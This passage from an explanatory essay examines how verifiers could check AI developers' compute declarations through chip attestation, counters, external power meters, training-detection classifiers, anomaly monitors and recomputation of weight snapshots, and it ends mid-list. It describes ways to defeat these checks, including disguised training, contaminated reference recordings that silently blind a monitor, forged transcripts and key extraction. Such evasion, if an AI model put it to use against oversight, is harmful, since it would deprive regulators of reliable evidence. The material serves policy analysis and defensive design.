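2. It examines the program, the data or both for signs that the declaration is right. During training, for example, the weights should take part in the exchanges through which chips combine their results, and should be the main output at the end.
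3. It checks whatever the rules require, such as the result of a safety evaluation.
4. It signs the outcome, or signs a log that the verifier can test later.

The verifier can also run its own checks inside a trusted execution environment, so that the developer does not learn exactly what they are. Limiting the result to a few bits can protect the developer's secrets, much as an information barrier protects a warhead's design.

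This kind of certificate would be more like a reading than a code measurement, because it would describe something that happened. It would also be only as accurate as the examination of the program and data. If the system software mistook training for inference, it would put a valid signature on a false certificate. Baker and colleagues list this examination as an unsolved problem, especially when a developer deliberately makes its program hard to analyse.

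### Is the declaration accurate?

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) says a verifier must test whether declarations are accurate, complete and compliant with policy. She wrote the post as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty to restrict AI development. In her example, a company declares that its data centre of 10,000 GPUs only runs certain finished models, and supplies a log to support this. Each log entry lists a time, a server, a model, an input and an output, with hashes in place of anything secret. These hashes are commitments, which fix the data without revealing them, so the company cannot swap in different data if a verifier later asks for them.

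A log entry is accurate if the server did the work it describes, and attestation can verify part of this. Suppose the program that writes the log also hashes the model that the server loads. If the verifier has studied the program and the attestation shows that the server started it, the verifier has good reason to believe that the hash is of the model the server loaded.

The word "inference" in the same entry is much weaker evidence if the company chose it. The signature covers both the word and the hashes, but that only stops anyone from changing the word afterwards. An AI chip's log should therefore mark claims the company supplied, as C2PA's manifests mark "gathered" assertions.

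Software can try to classify a workload from side effects such as power use and network traffic. In cooperative cloud environments, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested them on developers who try to disguise their training. O'Gara and colleagues expect some developers would try.

An unmeasured setting can also make a declaration inaccurate. The launch measurement covers certain files, but a program's behaviour may also depend on things outside them, such as the options someone types when starting it. Gloria Z calls the requirement to cover everything that matters "measurement completeness". She thinks gaps in coverage are perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised them in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service.

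Suppose a training program reads the amount of text to use from a setting that the launch measurement doesn't cover. In the earlier example, 9 trillion tokens kept the run below the EU's threshold and 12 trillion put it above. The code measurement would be the same in both cases. It would correctly identify the program, just as the GPS receiver's key identified the receiver in simulated mode.

The remedy is also similar, which is to make the signature cover the settings. Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services, includes its configuration file in what the processor measures at launch. A small program starts first, enforces that configuration, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the report. The verifier still has to work out which settings matter, and a training program can have a very large number of them.

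Hashing a model requires the same care. If the procedure leaves out the order of some values, for instance, two models that behave differently could have the same hash, even if the hash function is sound.

### Does the work follow the rules?

A declaration is policy-adherent if the declared work follows the applicable rules. In Gloria Z's scheme, an inference service might have to pass every request through a safety filter and record how much computation it used. Attestation can show that the service started from the approved files, but someone first has to decide whether those files do what the rules require.

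Checking what an attested program does means reading its source code and confirming that the running program was built from it. Ideally, anyone could rebuild the program from the same source and get an identical file with the same hash. Many build procedures do not allow this because small details vary between builds. Developers may also refuse to publish code that contains their own techniques. Attestation is therefore most useful for a small program that both sides have agreed on, and less useful for a training system that engineers change every day.

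A rule about training data raises a further problem, because a hash can identify a data set that the verifier has already approved but cannot show what a new one contains. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a trusted execution environment could check data for high-risk material without showing them to the verifier. They also note that only some of the GPUs in a large run handle the input data, and it is not clear how to check the data reliably in that case.

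Even if the approved files comply with the rules, the launch measurement only shows that they were there at the start. It does not show that the server ever ran the safety filter, or that nobody has changed the filter since. Gloria Z points out that someone who takes control of the operating system inside the virtual machine can alter programs and settings after launch. A new nonce does not help much, because a chip that started in March can still sign the same launch measurement in June.

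One defence is to build the virtual machine without any tools for changing it, such as remote login or a software installer. A model's owner can also withhold the key to its weights until an attestation passes.

Other defences make later changes visible. Baker and colleagues suggest a secure counter that goes up with every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware. If the counter has not moved since the last inspection, the approved firmware has been present throughout, which is a much stronger finding than that it was present at launch. The counter covers only the firmware, however, and the developer's own programs may change many times in the same period.

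### Is anything missing?

A declaration is complete if it omits no significant computation. Undeclared compute is computation that ran but appears in no declaration. Attestation is weakest at ruling this out, because each report covers only one virtual machine. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describes running several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. The isolation that protects customers from one another also prevents an attested virtual machine from observing its neighbours. In Gloria Z's example, the company could attest to a fully compliant virtual machine while another on the same hardware did something else.

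She works out how much a small omission could matter. Suppose 1% of the data centre's capacity goes undeclared, and each of its 10,000 GPUs can perform 10^15 FLOP per second. The time to reach 10^24 FLOP, the stricter threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, is

10^24 / (0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a rough estimate. The figure assumes the GPUs run at full speed. At 40% utilisation they would need about 290 days, still less than a year. To rule out such a run over a whole year, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.8% of the capacity if the GPUs ran at 40% utilisation, or all but 0.3% if they ran at full speed. By comparison, the log in the previous section left the size of a run uncertain by about a third.

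Baker and colleagues propose several ways to find missing certificates. Each chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued and sign that count together with the verifier's nonce. If the count is 415 and the developer has supplied 412 certificates, three are missing. Another option is to restrict a chip's functions unless it regularly receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived.

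A third method is to add up the chip-hours recorded in each job's certificate and compare the total with what the data centre could have provided. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips can provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates account for 98% of that, 144,000 chip-hours are unexplained. At full speed, those hours could produce 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the treaty threshold in one month. The gap might also have a harmless cause, since O'Gara and colleagues note that failures of AI chips in large clusters are too common to ignore. A verifier who wants a tight bound therefore needs evidence about idle and broken chips as well as busy ones.

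A developer could also make the total look right by overstating the chip-hours of its declared jobs and using the difference for something else. To rule this out, the verifier needs either a chip-hour count it can trust or an independent estimate of how much computation each declared job should have needed.

Attestation would not reveal a data centre that the verifier did not know about. A missing attestation is suspicious only if the verifier knew the chip existed and expected an attestation from it. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden chips as a separate task, to which national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could contribute.

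### Counters inside the chip

A meter that counted a chip's activity could provide the readings missing from the joined report. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities a chip could count. The last column shows what each would leave uncertain about a training run.

| Quantity counted | What it would indicate | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip was active | How much arithmetic it did in each cycle |
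| Uses of the floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Whether the results went into the declared model |
| Uses of the integer units | High-speed matrix multiplication | The same, and whether the law counts the operations |
| Data moved to and from memory | Use of weights and batches of data | Whether the weights belonged to the declared model |
| Data moved between chips | Work spread across several chips | Whether the work was training or inference |
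| Energy | How hard the chip worked | What kind of work it did |

Such a counter can count many of these events directly, whereas a thermometer has to infer temperature from a voltage. But even a perfect count of operations would not be enough to determine the legal figure for training compute, because that figure excludes some operations.

O'Gara and colleagues report an argument by another researcher, Petrie, for counting clock cycles, which are fairly easy to track and less open to tampering. Cycles do not show utilisation, but they do set a maximum:

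operations ≤ clock cycles × greatest number of operations per cycle

If a chip can perform at most 500,000 operations per cycle and its cycle counter has advanced by 10^15, it has performed at most 5 × 10^20 operations. That could be enough for a treaty that sets an upper limit on operations, because a party whose maximum is below the limit has complied whatever its utilisation was. The bound is less helpful if the limit is close to what the party's ordinary commercial work requires, since an honest party's calculated maximum could then exceed the limit even if its actual use did not.

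The count must also stay unaltered until it is signed. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory access, data traffic and power. Engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a determined opponent.

Another obstacle is that Nvidia disables all of the H100's performance counters when the chip runs in confidential mode with full protection, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets from the chip's activity. A verifier therefore gets no counts in the mode that gives customers the strongest attestation. A separate developer mode allows performance debugging, but the attestation report shows when it is on.

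Detailed counts can help to check a declaration, but they also reveal what a customer is doing. One total per day would presumably reveal far less than thousands of counts per second, and might be enough for the bookkeeping. A daily total would still require a counter that works in confidential mode and that the owner cannot reset.

O'Gara and colleagues describe how such a meter could work. A secure part of the chip would hold the meter and a private key for signing its counts. The chip's maker or owner would share the matching public key before counting began. They leave open which quantities to meter and how to do it securely, given that the meter is an obvious target for tampering. In April 2026, Ansari cited a finding that no functional prototypes existed yet.

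It is difficult to build a meter that both the owner and the verifier have reason to trust, but space on the chip does not seem to be the obstacle. Ansari describes a design by Petrie with 10,000 small security blocks, each of which tracks how much computation the chip may still perform. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100.

### What "unaltered" rests on

The joined report, the certificates and any future meter can be trusted only if nobody has obtained the private keys or changed the hardware. Nvidia, Intel and AMD create or certify the keys for their own chips. Gloria Z explains that anyone who has such a key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce a valid attestation for any code without having the chip.

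Nvidia also publishes the reference values for its firmware and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. In RFC 9334's terms, it is both the endorser and the supplier of reference values. A government that distrusts Nvidia would have to take several of the company's statements on trust.

In a joined report, one manufacturer vouches for the main processor and another for the GPU, so a single corrupted key can be enough to misrepresent one part of the machine. This gives less protection than Simmons's scheme for seismic data, in which each side authenticated the same record. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are also all American, and Gloria Z thinks that relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty.

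The physical chip also has to match its published design. Malicious firmware might report a false hash of itself, so Baker and colleagues suggest removing a random sample of chips, stripping them down and scanning each layer under an electron microscope. Inspectors would compare the scans with the claimed layout, then check that the design contains no hidden functions. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Examining many copies at once would save time but would be expensive, and inspectors might examine only the part that handles keys. The same examination could confirm the chip's true peak speed, which a verifier needs for any bound based on clock cycles.

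Today's chips are much less open than that. Gu and colleagues read every address in one 16-megabyte region through which a server controls an H100. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, which suggests that the chip's firewall was working. But 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public documentation explains what they all do. They also found that some control information passing between the main processor and the GPU was unencrypted. They reported their findings to Nvidia and called on it to explain the exposed fields.

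The owner of a data centre has unlimited time alone with the hardware. Confidential computing offers some protection against a dishonest operator, but Gu and colleagues note that it isn't designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have already published attacks that break attestation using physical access, and Gloria Z expects that a government trying to evade a treaty would find it relatively easy to extract keys.

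How much this matters depends on who the prover is. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish provers who spend little on cheating and fear discovery, provers who would spend a great deal but still want to hide it, and provers who don't mind being caught. Attestation may be good enough when the prover is a company that risks a European Commission fine over one misreported run, but it is much less reassuring when the prover is a state with its own chip laboratories.

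Gloria Z thinks most of the weaknesses can be fixed, and is encouraged by open designs for security chips, some of which are already in commercial products. Ansari argues that hardware that can be tampered with is acceptable as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Seals on nuclear equipment have the same aim. Until verifiers have chips of that kind, they will want some evidence from equipment that the prover does not control. Baker and colleagues note that if everyone trusted the counters inside the chip, estimating computation would not require outside sensors such as power meters.

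## Can an external power meter show how much computation ran?

An AI chip's owner might falsify a count made inside the chip, but would find it harder to falsify readings from a power meter that belongs to the verifier. The verifier can choose, calibrate and seal the meter and clamp it to the cable that feeds the chips, so the readings do not pass through any hardware or software that the owner controls. Verifiers could also fit such meters to existing data centres, whereas trustworthy counters would require new chips.

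A chip uses energy regardless of what its owner declares, much as plutonium gives off radiation, but the total energy used doesn't show what the chip did with it.

Suppose the meter shows that a rack of AI chips used 500 kilowatt-hours on Monday. If the meter is accurate and on the right cable, that reading is genuine. It shows roughly how many operations the chips ran only if a very different amount of computation could not have used the same energy.

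### Why energy does not give a count

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple description of a chip's power:

P = r × F + P_0

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation uses, and P_0 is the overhead, the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling and current leaking through idle circuits. Over a whole period, the energy is

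E = r × C + E_0

where C is the total number of operations, r is now their average cost and E_0 is the overhead energy. If r and E_0 were fixed and known, the verifier could subtract E_0 from the reading, divide by r, and get C.

An external power meter alone can't show how much computation ran, because the energy per operation varies. It depends on the number format, the values of the numbers, how far the data travel through the chip's memory, and the supply voltage, which usually rises with the clock speed. The prover controls all of these and the meter measures none of them, so different amounts of computation can produce the same reading.

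The energy used per operation varies widely in practice. On an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a ratio of about 25. The number format mattered most, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of almost two, and the location of the data by only 4%, although a program that used memory more heavily would probably show a larger effect. The researchers could not control the clock speed, so they estimated from published figures that voltage adds a factor of about 1.5.

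### Two limits on undeclared work

A power reading alone therefore gives little information about how much computation ran. Kimpson and colleagues ask the narrower question of how much undeclared work a chip could have done, on top of the work its developer declared, without using a suspiciously large amount of energy.

Estimating computation from an external power meter assumes that the meter is trustworthy and that all the declared work really ran. The meter cannot confirm the second assumption. If the developer declared work that never ran, the energy set aside for it could have gone to something else, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the work ran, for example from recomputation.

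The first limit comes from energy. Let D be the number of declared operations, each of which costs between r_low and r_high, and let the overhead energy lie between O_low and O_high. Honest work could have used as much as r_high × D + O_high, so the verifier has no reason to object to any reading up to that level. But the declared work and the overhead may really have used as little as r_low × D + O_low. If an undeclared operation costs at least r_hidden, the difference could have paid for

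undeclared operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + (O_high − O_low)] / r_hidden

The second limit is capacity, because undeclared work also needs time on the chip. If the chip can perform at most M operations in the period, then

undeclared operations ≤ M − D

(If the undeclared work uses a number format that the chip processes twice as fast, this limit doubles.) The verifier can rely on whichever limit is lower.

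An example with invented numbers shows how the limits interact. Suppose a chip can perform 100 units of computation in four days, where one unit is 10^18 operations. The verifier knows that declared work uses 1 to 2 megajoules per unit, that undeclared work uses at least 1 megajoule per unit, and that overhead uses 20 to 30 megajoules over the four days.

Suppose the developer declares 40 units. That work and its overhead could have used up to 40 × 2 + 30 = 110 megajoules, and the meter reads exactly 110, so the reading is consistent with the declaration. But they may have used only 40 × 1 + 20 = 60 megajoules. The other 50 could have powered 50 undeclared units, and the chip had capacity for 60. The verifier therefore cannot rule out that the chip did more undeclared work than declared work.

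| Units declared | Undeclared units that the energy allows | Undeclared units that fit on the chip | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The bound is highest for a chip that is about half busy. A nearly idle chip has little declared work to account for extra energy, and a nearly full one has little time left for other work. The table assumes the highest reading that would not cause suspicion. If the developer declared 40 units and the meter read 70 megajoules, only 10 megajoules would be unexplained, and the bound would fall from 50 units to 10. So a developer can clear itself of suspicion more easily if its work uses little energy.

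### What the A100 measurements show

Kimpson and colleagues express the bound as a share of the work the chip could have done in the declared number format, running at full speed for the whole period. They start with a verifier who has only the meter and a confirmed number format, then add knowledge or assumptions one at a time.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Undeclared work it cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
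|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier has also rerun the declared work, at a known clock speed, and measured its energy | 0.34 |
| Undeclared operations also cost at least as much as those in a tested piece of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was also never cold during the period | 0.059 |

A value of 1.16 means that the verifier could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity, even though the chip had also used 42% of that capacity for declared work. The total can exceed 100% because the undeclared work may use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 can process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used in the declared work. If both used 16-bit numbers, the worst case would be 0.66.

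These figures are upper bounds that assume everything favours the prover at once, which may not be possible for any real program. To test how much undeclared work could be hidden in practice, the researchers ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with undeclared work. Every dishonest job passed the energy test, and the undeclared work in one of them reached 0.41 of capacity. Its declared work was only about 0.22, a little over half as much. The true worst case for a meter combined with a known number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be too much for most agreements.

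The smaller numbers in the table depend on conditions that are hard to meet. Rerunning the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the original run's clock speed; otherwise the bound stays at about 1. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might detect it. The 0.34 bound also assumes that the verifier's chips use almost exactly as much energy per operation as the prover's. Four A100s of the same model matched to within 2–3%, but the larger gap one might expect between different manufacturers' chips would raise the bound to about 0.54.

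The next step, to 0.071, rests on an assumption rather than a new observation of the prover's chip. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which accomplishes nothing, so the researchers assumed that useful undeclared work would take as much energy as running part of a language model. That raised the minimum energy from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules. The assumption is sensible, but they tested only two versions of one model's layer and do not claim that all useful work takes that much energy.

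Even 0.059 leaves room for a lot of computation. If the same share applied to Gloria Z's hypothetical data centre of 10,000 GPUs, the undeclared work could reach 10^24 operations in

10^24 / (0.059 × 10,000 × 10^15) ≈ 1.7 × 10^6 seconds

or about 20 days. Nobody has shown that it would apply, because Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the bound for many chips that share power and cooling. They also took their energy readings from the A100's own counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was cheating. An external meter would also register cooling and losses in the power supply, so the uncertainty about overhead would grow.

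### Telling training from other work

Total energy does not show how power use varied over time. That variation can help reveal what the computation was for, which may matter more to the verifier than the number of operations if an agreement bans training but allows inference. During training, a chip computes the model's output, works out how to adjust the parameters, and then updates them. Inference involves only the first step. In a large training cluster, the chips also stop computing at regular intervals to exchange results, so the whole facility's power falls and rises about once a second.

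Since Ansari's review in April 2026, three studies have tested classifiers on disguised training, each using readings from a different place. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled once a second nine quantities that Nvidia's chips already report to software, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a later relative of the H100, and took about 10 million samples a second. They recorded 1,610 five-second traces, including 680 of disguised training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter at the entrance to a whole data centre.

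| Study | Result without a specific focus on disguise | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of all samples classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of traces classified correctly, for AI models the classifier had not met before | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training runs detected | As few as 27% of five-minute windows detected, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

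All three methods worked well on ordinary training, and most disguises made little difference. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, each with a classifier that had not been trained on that family, and detected 15 of them at least 90% of the time. Disguised training was easier to detect on several GPUs, where detection rates were at least 99.6%, than on one. This is encouraging because leading models are trained on many GPUs.

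Their lowest detection rates came from disguises whose designers had studied the internal workings of an earlier version of the classifier. Once the researchers had added examples of a disguise to the training data, the classifier detected it every time. Unfamiliar disguises are therefore a much greater problem than familiar ones, and a published detection rate applies only to disguises that someone has thought of. A verifier would have good reason to keep some of its methods secret, as Kouzes and colleagues advise nuclear inspectors to do.

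Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for a short dip in the current while the chip updates the model's parameters, which raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98%. But they devised the rule after seeing how that disguise looked in their recordings, so the figure is weaker evidence that the rule would catch a new one. Their four disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. That might deter a company racing its competitors, but perhaps not a government with spare chips.

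Rahman and Tajdari argue that training disguised as inference must still use a minimum amount of energy, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. This helps a verifier who knows how many tokens the chip processed. Without that number, a long inference job and a shorter training job can use the same energy, and the A100 experiments measured this ambiguity.

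Their method also depends on accurate counter readings from the chip. They say that a real system would need protected counters, signed readings and attested monitoring software, so it would have the same weaknesses as attested chips. The external probe doesn't rely on the chip's counters, but someone has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably need to monitor continuously on site.

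### False alarms and long runs

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the samples in which no training took place. A day contains 2,880 half-minute samples, so a chip that never trained anything would cause about 88 false alarms a day if the errors were evenly spread. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training. A verifier watching thousands of chips for months needs to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

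Kimpson and colleagues show how to do this in their simulated data centre. Their detector follows the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down, with a method that engineers developed for tracking submarines by sonar. For each five-minute window, the researchers calculate *p*, the share of training-free windows that would look at least as much like training, and convert it into a score:

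e = 1 / (2 × √p)

The verifier then multiplies the scores of successive windows together. If there is no training, *e* averages 1, so the product rarely becomes large. If *p* is 0.01, *e* is 5, and five such windows in a row give 5^5 = 3,125. An unremarkable window, with a *p* of 0.5, has an *e* of 0.71 and lowers the product. The verifier raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. As long as the windows are independent, at most one in a thousand facilities that do no training will set off the alarm, however long the verifier watches.

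The strongest disguise got past the detector in up to 73% of individual windows. The combined test still caught 44% of runs disguised this way within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the rest would never have been caught, because their scores did not grow on average. In a small training experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result, so a prover would have needed almost twice as many chips or almost twice as much time. Nobody knows whether a leading model would need a similar amount of extra computation.

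An ordinary meter can do this if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. But no one has yet confirmed the results in a real data centre. The researchers based their model of training power on published measurements, but they built their own model of inference power and had not checked it against real recordings. They also left out facilities with enough energy storage to smooth the load, which some operators may install to protect the electricity grid. In such a facility, the verifier could put a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training to hide it.

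The rhythm is evidence of a repeating schedule, which need not be training. A company that processes documents in large regular batches could produce a similar pattern, and so could a GPU's own power controller. In both cases the reading would be genuine, but it would be wrong to infer training from it. The verifier would need further evidence to identify the cause, as with the small tremors that reached Sandia's seismometers.

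Developers may also object to detailed power readings because these can leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders recovered the structure and even the parameters of AI models from physical emissions. A slower meter might reveal less. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their own sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 samples a second, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. They did not test how much the lower rate protects the developer, and the two sides might still want an information barrier that releases only the classifier's result.

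### Comparing a chip with its permitted work

A classifier that learns from examples of training can fail when the prover disguises training to look unfamiliar. Another approach is to record what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. The prover then has to closely imitate one of a few permitted jobs, which should be harder than making training look unfamiliar.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings from a current probe. The permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. Kimpson fitted a model only to recordings of these three activities, so it had no examples of training. The model gives each five-second window a score that is higher the less the window resembles those recordings. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceeded in permitted recordings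 from another day. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

On the day of the main test, the chip ran permitted inference with 192 episodes of hidden training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Kimpson left out four that the recording had cut short. The monitor detected the other 188, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

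The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came while it was idle. Only 0.475 hours were text generation. The monitor raised no alarm in that time, but with so short a test the true rate could still be as high as

3 / 0.475 ≈ 6.3 alarms per hour

at the usual 95% confidence level. A company that runs inference all day would want a much longer trial. The 188 episodes also came from one type of hidden training, although the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows for the other types in earlier recordings. None of the disguises adapted to the monitor, and Kimpson did not include the one that had caused the other classifiers the most trouble.

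An alarm from this monitor means that the work was undeclared, but not necessarily that it was training. When Kimpson ran undeclared test programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time. Nuclear inspectors similarly treat an anomaly as a reason to investigate, though it may have an innocent explanation.

### Loud and silent failures

The result depends on the reference, the two sets of permitted recordings. Kimpson compares it to the template in warhead verification, which is useful only if the reference item is real. A short list of permitted inference jobs can serve as a template if the recordings contain those jobs and nothing else. However, the verifier has to make the recordings on the prover's chip, so the prover could interfere with them.

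Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is wrong.

| State of the reference | Alarms on permitted work | Hidden training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | One in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes caught |
| Idle time and prompt reading missing from both sets | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Caught, but hard to distinguish from the constant false alarms |
| Idle time and prompt reading missing from the first set, idle time present in the second | None | All 188 episodes missed |
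| A little training present in the second set | Fewer than before | One hidden run missed entirely |

In the second row, the inspectors forgot to record some permitted work, so the monitor constantly flags that work and they soon realise that something is wrong. The prover also has a reason to complain, since it is doing only what it declared.

The verifier gets no warning of the failures in the last two rows. If the second set contains work that is missing from the first, that work gets a high score. The threshold then has to rise until only 5% of the second set exceeds it, which puts hidden training below the threshold too. Permitted work raises no alarm, so the verifier cannot distinguish a monitor that misses hidden training from a working monitor on an honest prover's hardware.

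The second set had 340 windows, and adding 18 windows of training, about 5% of the enlarged set, was enough to make the monitor miss one hidden run completely. Training in the first set has a similar effect, because the model learns to classify it as permitted. When training made up 7% of that set, the monitor missed every window of another run of the same kind.

The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording closely enough to be sure no training takes place. One visit is not enough, because in a smaller trial, a reference recorded over a few minutes of a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. The reference also has to be larger when a company declares more work. Kimpson used one small model with 168 million parameters, but a large company might run dozens of much bigger ones under constantly changing demand, and nobody has tested how many recordings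 that would take.

Verifiers can look for silent failures with a positive control, which is a sample that should cause an alarm. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they put a known radioactive source in front of a detector. For a power monitor, the verifier runs some training openly and checks that the monitor flags it. In Kimpson's test, the working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the monitor that had missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of those windows, so a single control run would have exposed the failure.

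The same control would not have revealed the fault in the monitor whose second set contained 18 windows of training. That monitor still flagged more than 99.66% of ordinary training, which looks very different from permitted work, but it missed the hidden run, which looked much more like permitted work. Kimpson concludes that a control has to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training it stands for does. A verifier can build the monitor without examples of disguised training, but needs good examples to test it.

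## Can recomputation and timed challenges test a declaration?

A power monitor can flag unusual work, but neither it nor a signature check can confirm that a declared job produced the declared result. A verifier can test this by running the job again. If a developer declares that program *f*, given input *x*, produced output *y*, the verifier needs *f* and *x* and compares the new output with *y*.

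Repeating all the work would take as much computation as doing it the first time, and developers would not want to hand over their data and programs. A verifier would therefore have to check small random samples without taking the data away.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this for training. (Chinchilla is a language model.) A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, and every training step changes them. The weights in a chip's memory at a random moment are therefore a trace of the run up to that point. The scheme works like this:

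1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the work and hashes the weights in memory. The developer stores the weights, and the hash commits it to them.
2. For every run, the developer also keeps a training transcript. This contains the settings, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at regular intervals.
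3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The developer supplies a transcript that accounts for each hash.
5. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_(i+k), which are *k* training steps apart. Starting from W_i, it repeats those steps with the declared data and gets W′_(i+k). It accepts the segment if

‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

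where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is a small tolerance. If the transcript passes, the verifier can use it to check the rules, such as a limit on training compute.

The scheme uses attestation to show that a chip ran the snapshot firmware. An owner with physical access could defeat the attestation, so the inspectors also look for the damage that most such tampering leaves.

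To protect the developer's secrets, the reruns would take place in a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this kind of shared trust "a tall order".

The inspectors do not need to examine every chip. Let *q* be the share of the developer's chips that took part in a forbidden run, *f* the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and *T* the length of the run in days. If snapshots occur at random, a chip from the run holds at least one with probability 1 − e^(−fT). The chance that *s* inspected chips include one of these is

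P(catch) = 1 − [1 − q × (1 − e^(−fT))]^s

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s. A 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,860 of them at full speed, so *q* is 0.0386. With one snapshot every ten days, inspecting 62 chips gives a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit gives a figure of 771 inspections a year for a slightly smaller run, and 24,300 a year for a run the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The method therefore works best for the largest runs.

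The 90% figure applies only to runs that use at least twice the permitted compute. A snapshot from the first half of such a run would not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit estimated that checking ten million chips worldwide for runs of this size would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the scheme could provide no evidence about them.

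### False transcripts

Shavit's idea of rerunning segments comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which was about proving who had trained a model. A thief may have the final weights and even the training data, but only the person who trained the model has the transcript of how the data produced those weights. In that setting, forging a transcript is worthwhile only if it takes less computation than honest training, so a method is good enough if it makes forgery take more.

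Shavit reports that later researchers produced false transcripts that passed the original method's checks, and that nobody had yet found a version with a mathematical guarantee. A developer under an international agreement is also a more capable forger than a thief, because it has the true transcript to work from and might be willing to use twice the computation to hide a forbidden run.

One defence is to have the developer commit to its settings and data before training starts. At that point it cannot know which weights the chip will hold at the snapshot, so it cannot prepare a false transcript that leads to them. Committing to data in advance is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data during training. Shavit also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

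*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment, so the verifier can keep the compute-heavy reruns for the few segments that look suspicious. These checks make forgery harder, but they don't give the kind of assurance that a valid signature gives about unaltered data.

### Recording traffic instead of memory

Shavit's scheme depends on special firmware, which the verifier has to trust. A newer design, which was still a working draft in 2026, gets its evidence from the network cables instead and so could use chips that already exist. It relies on network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The steps are:

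1. The two sides enclose a group of AI servers so that data can enter and leave only through tapped cables.
2. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stores the traffic itself. The developer also gets a copy of everything the tap sends, and can confirm that only hashes leave the building.
3. The developer declares what the hashes represent. For example, a certain range might cover one user's request and the model's answer.
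4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
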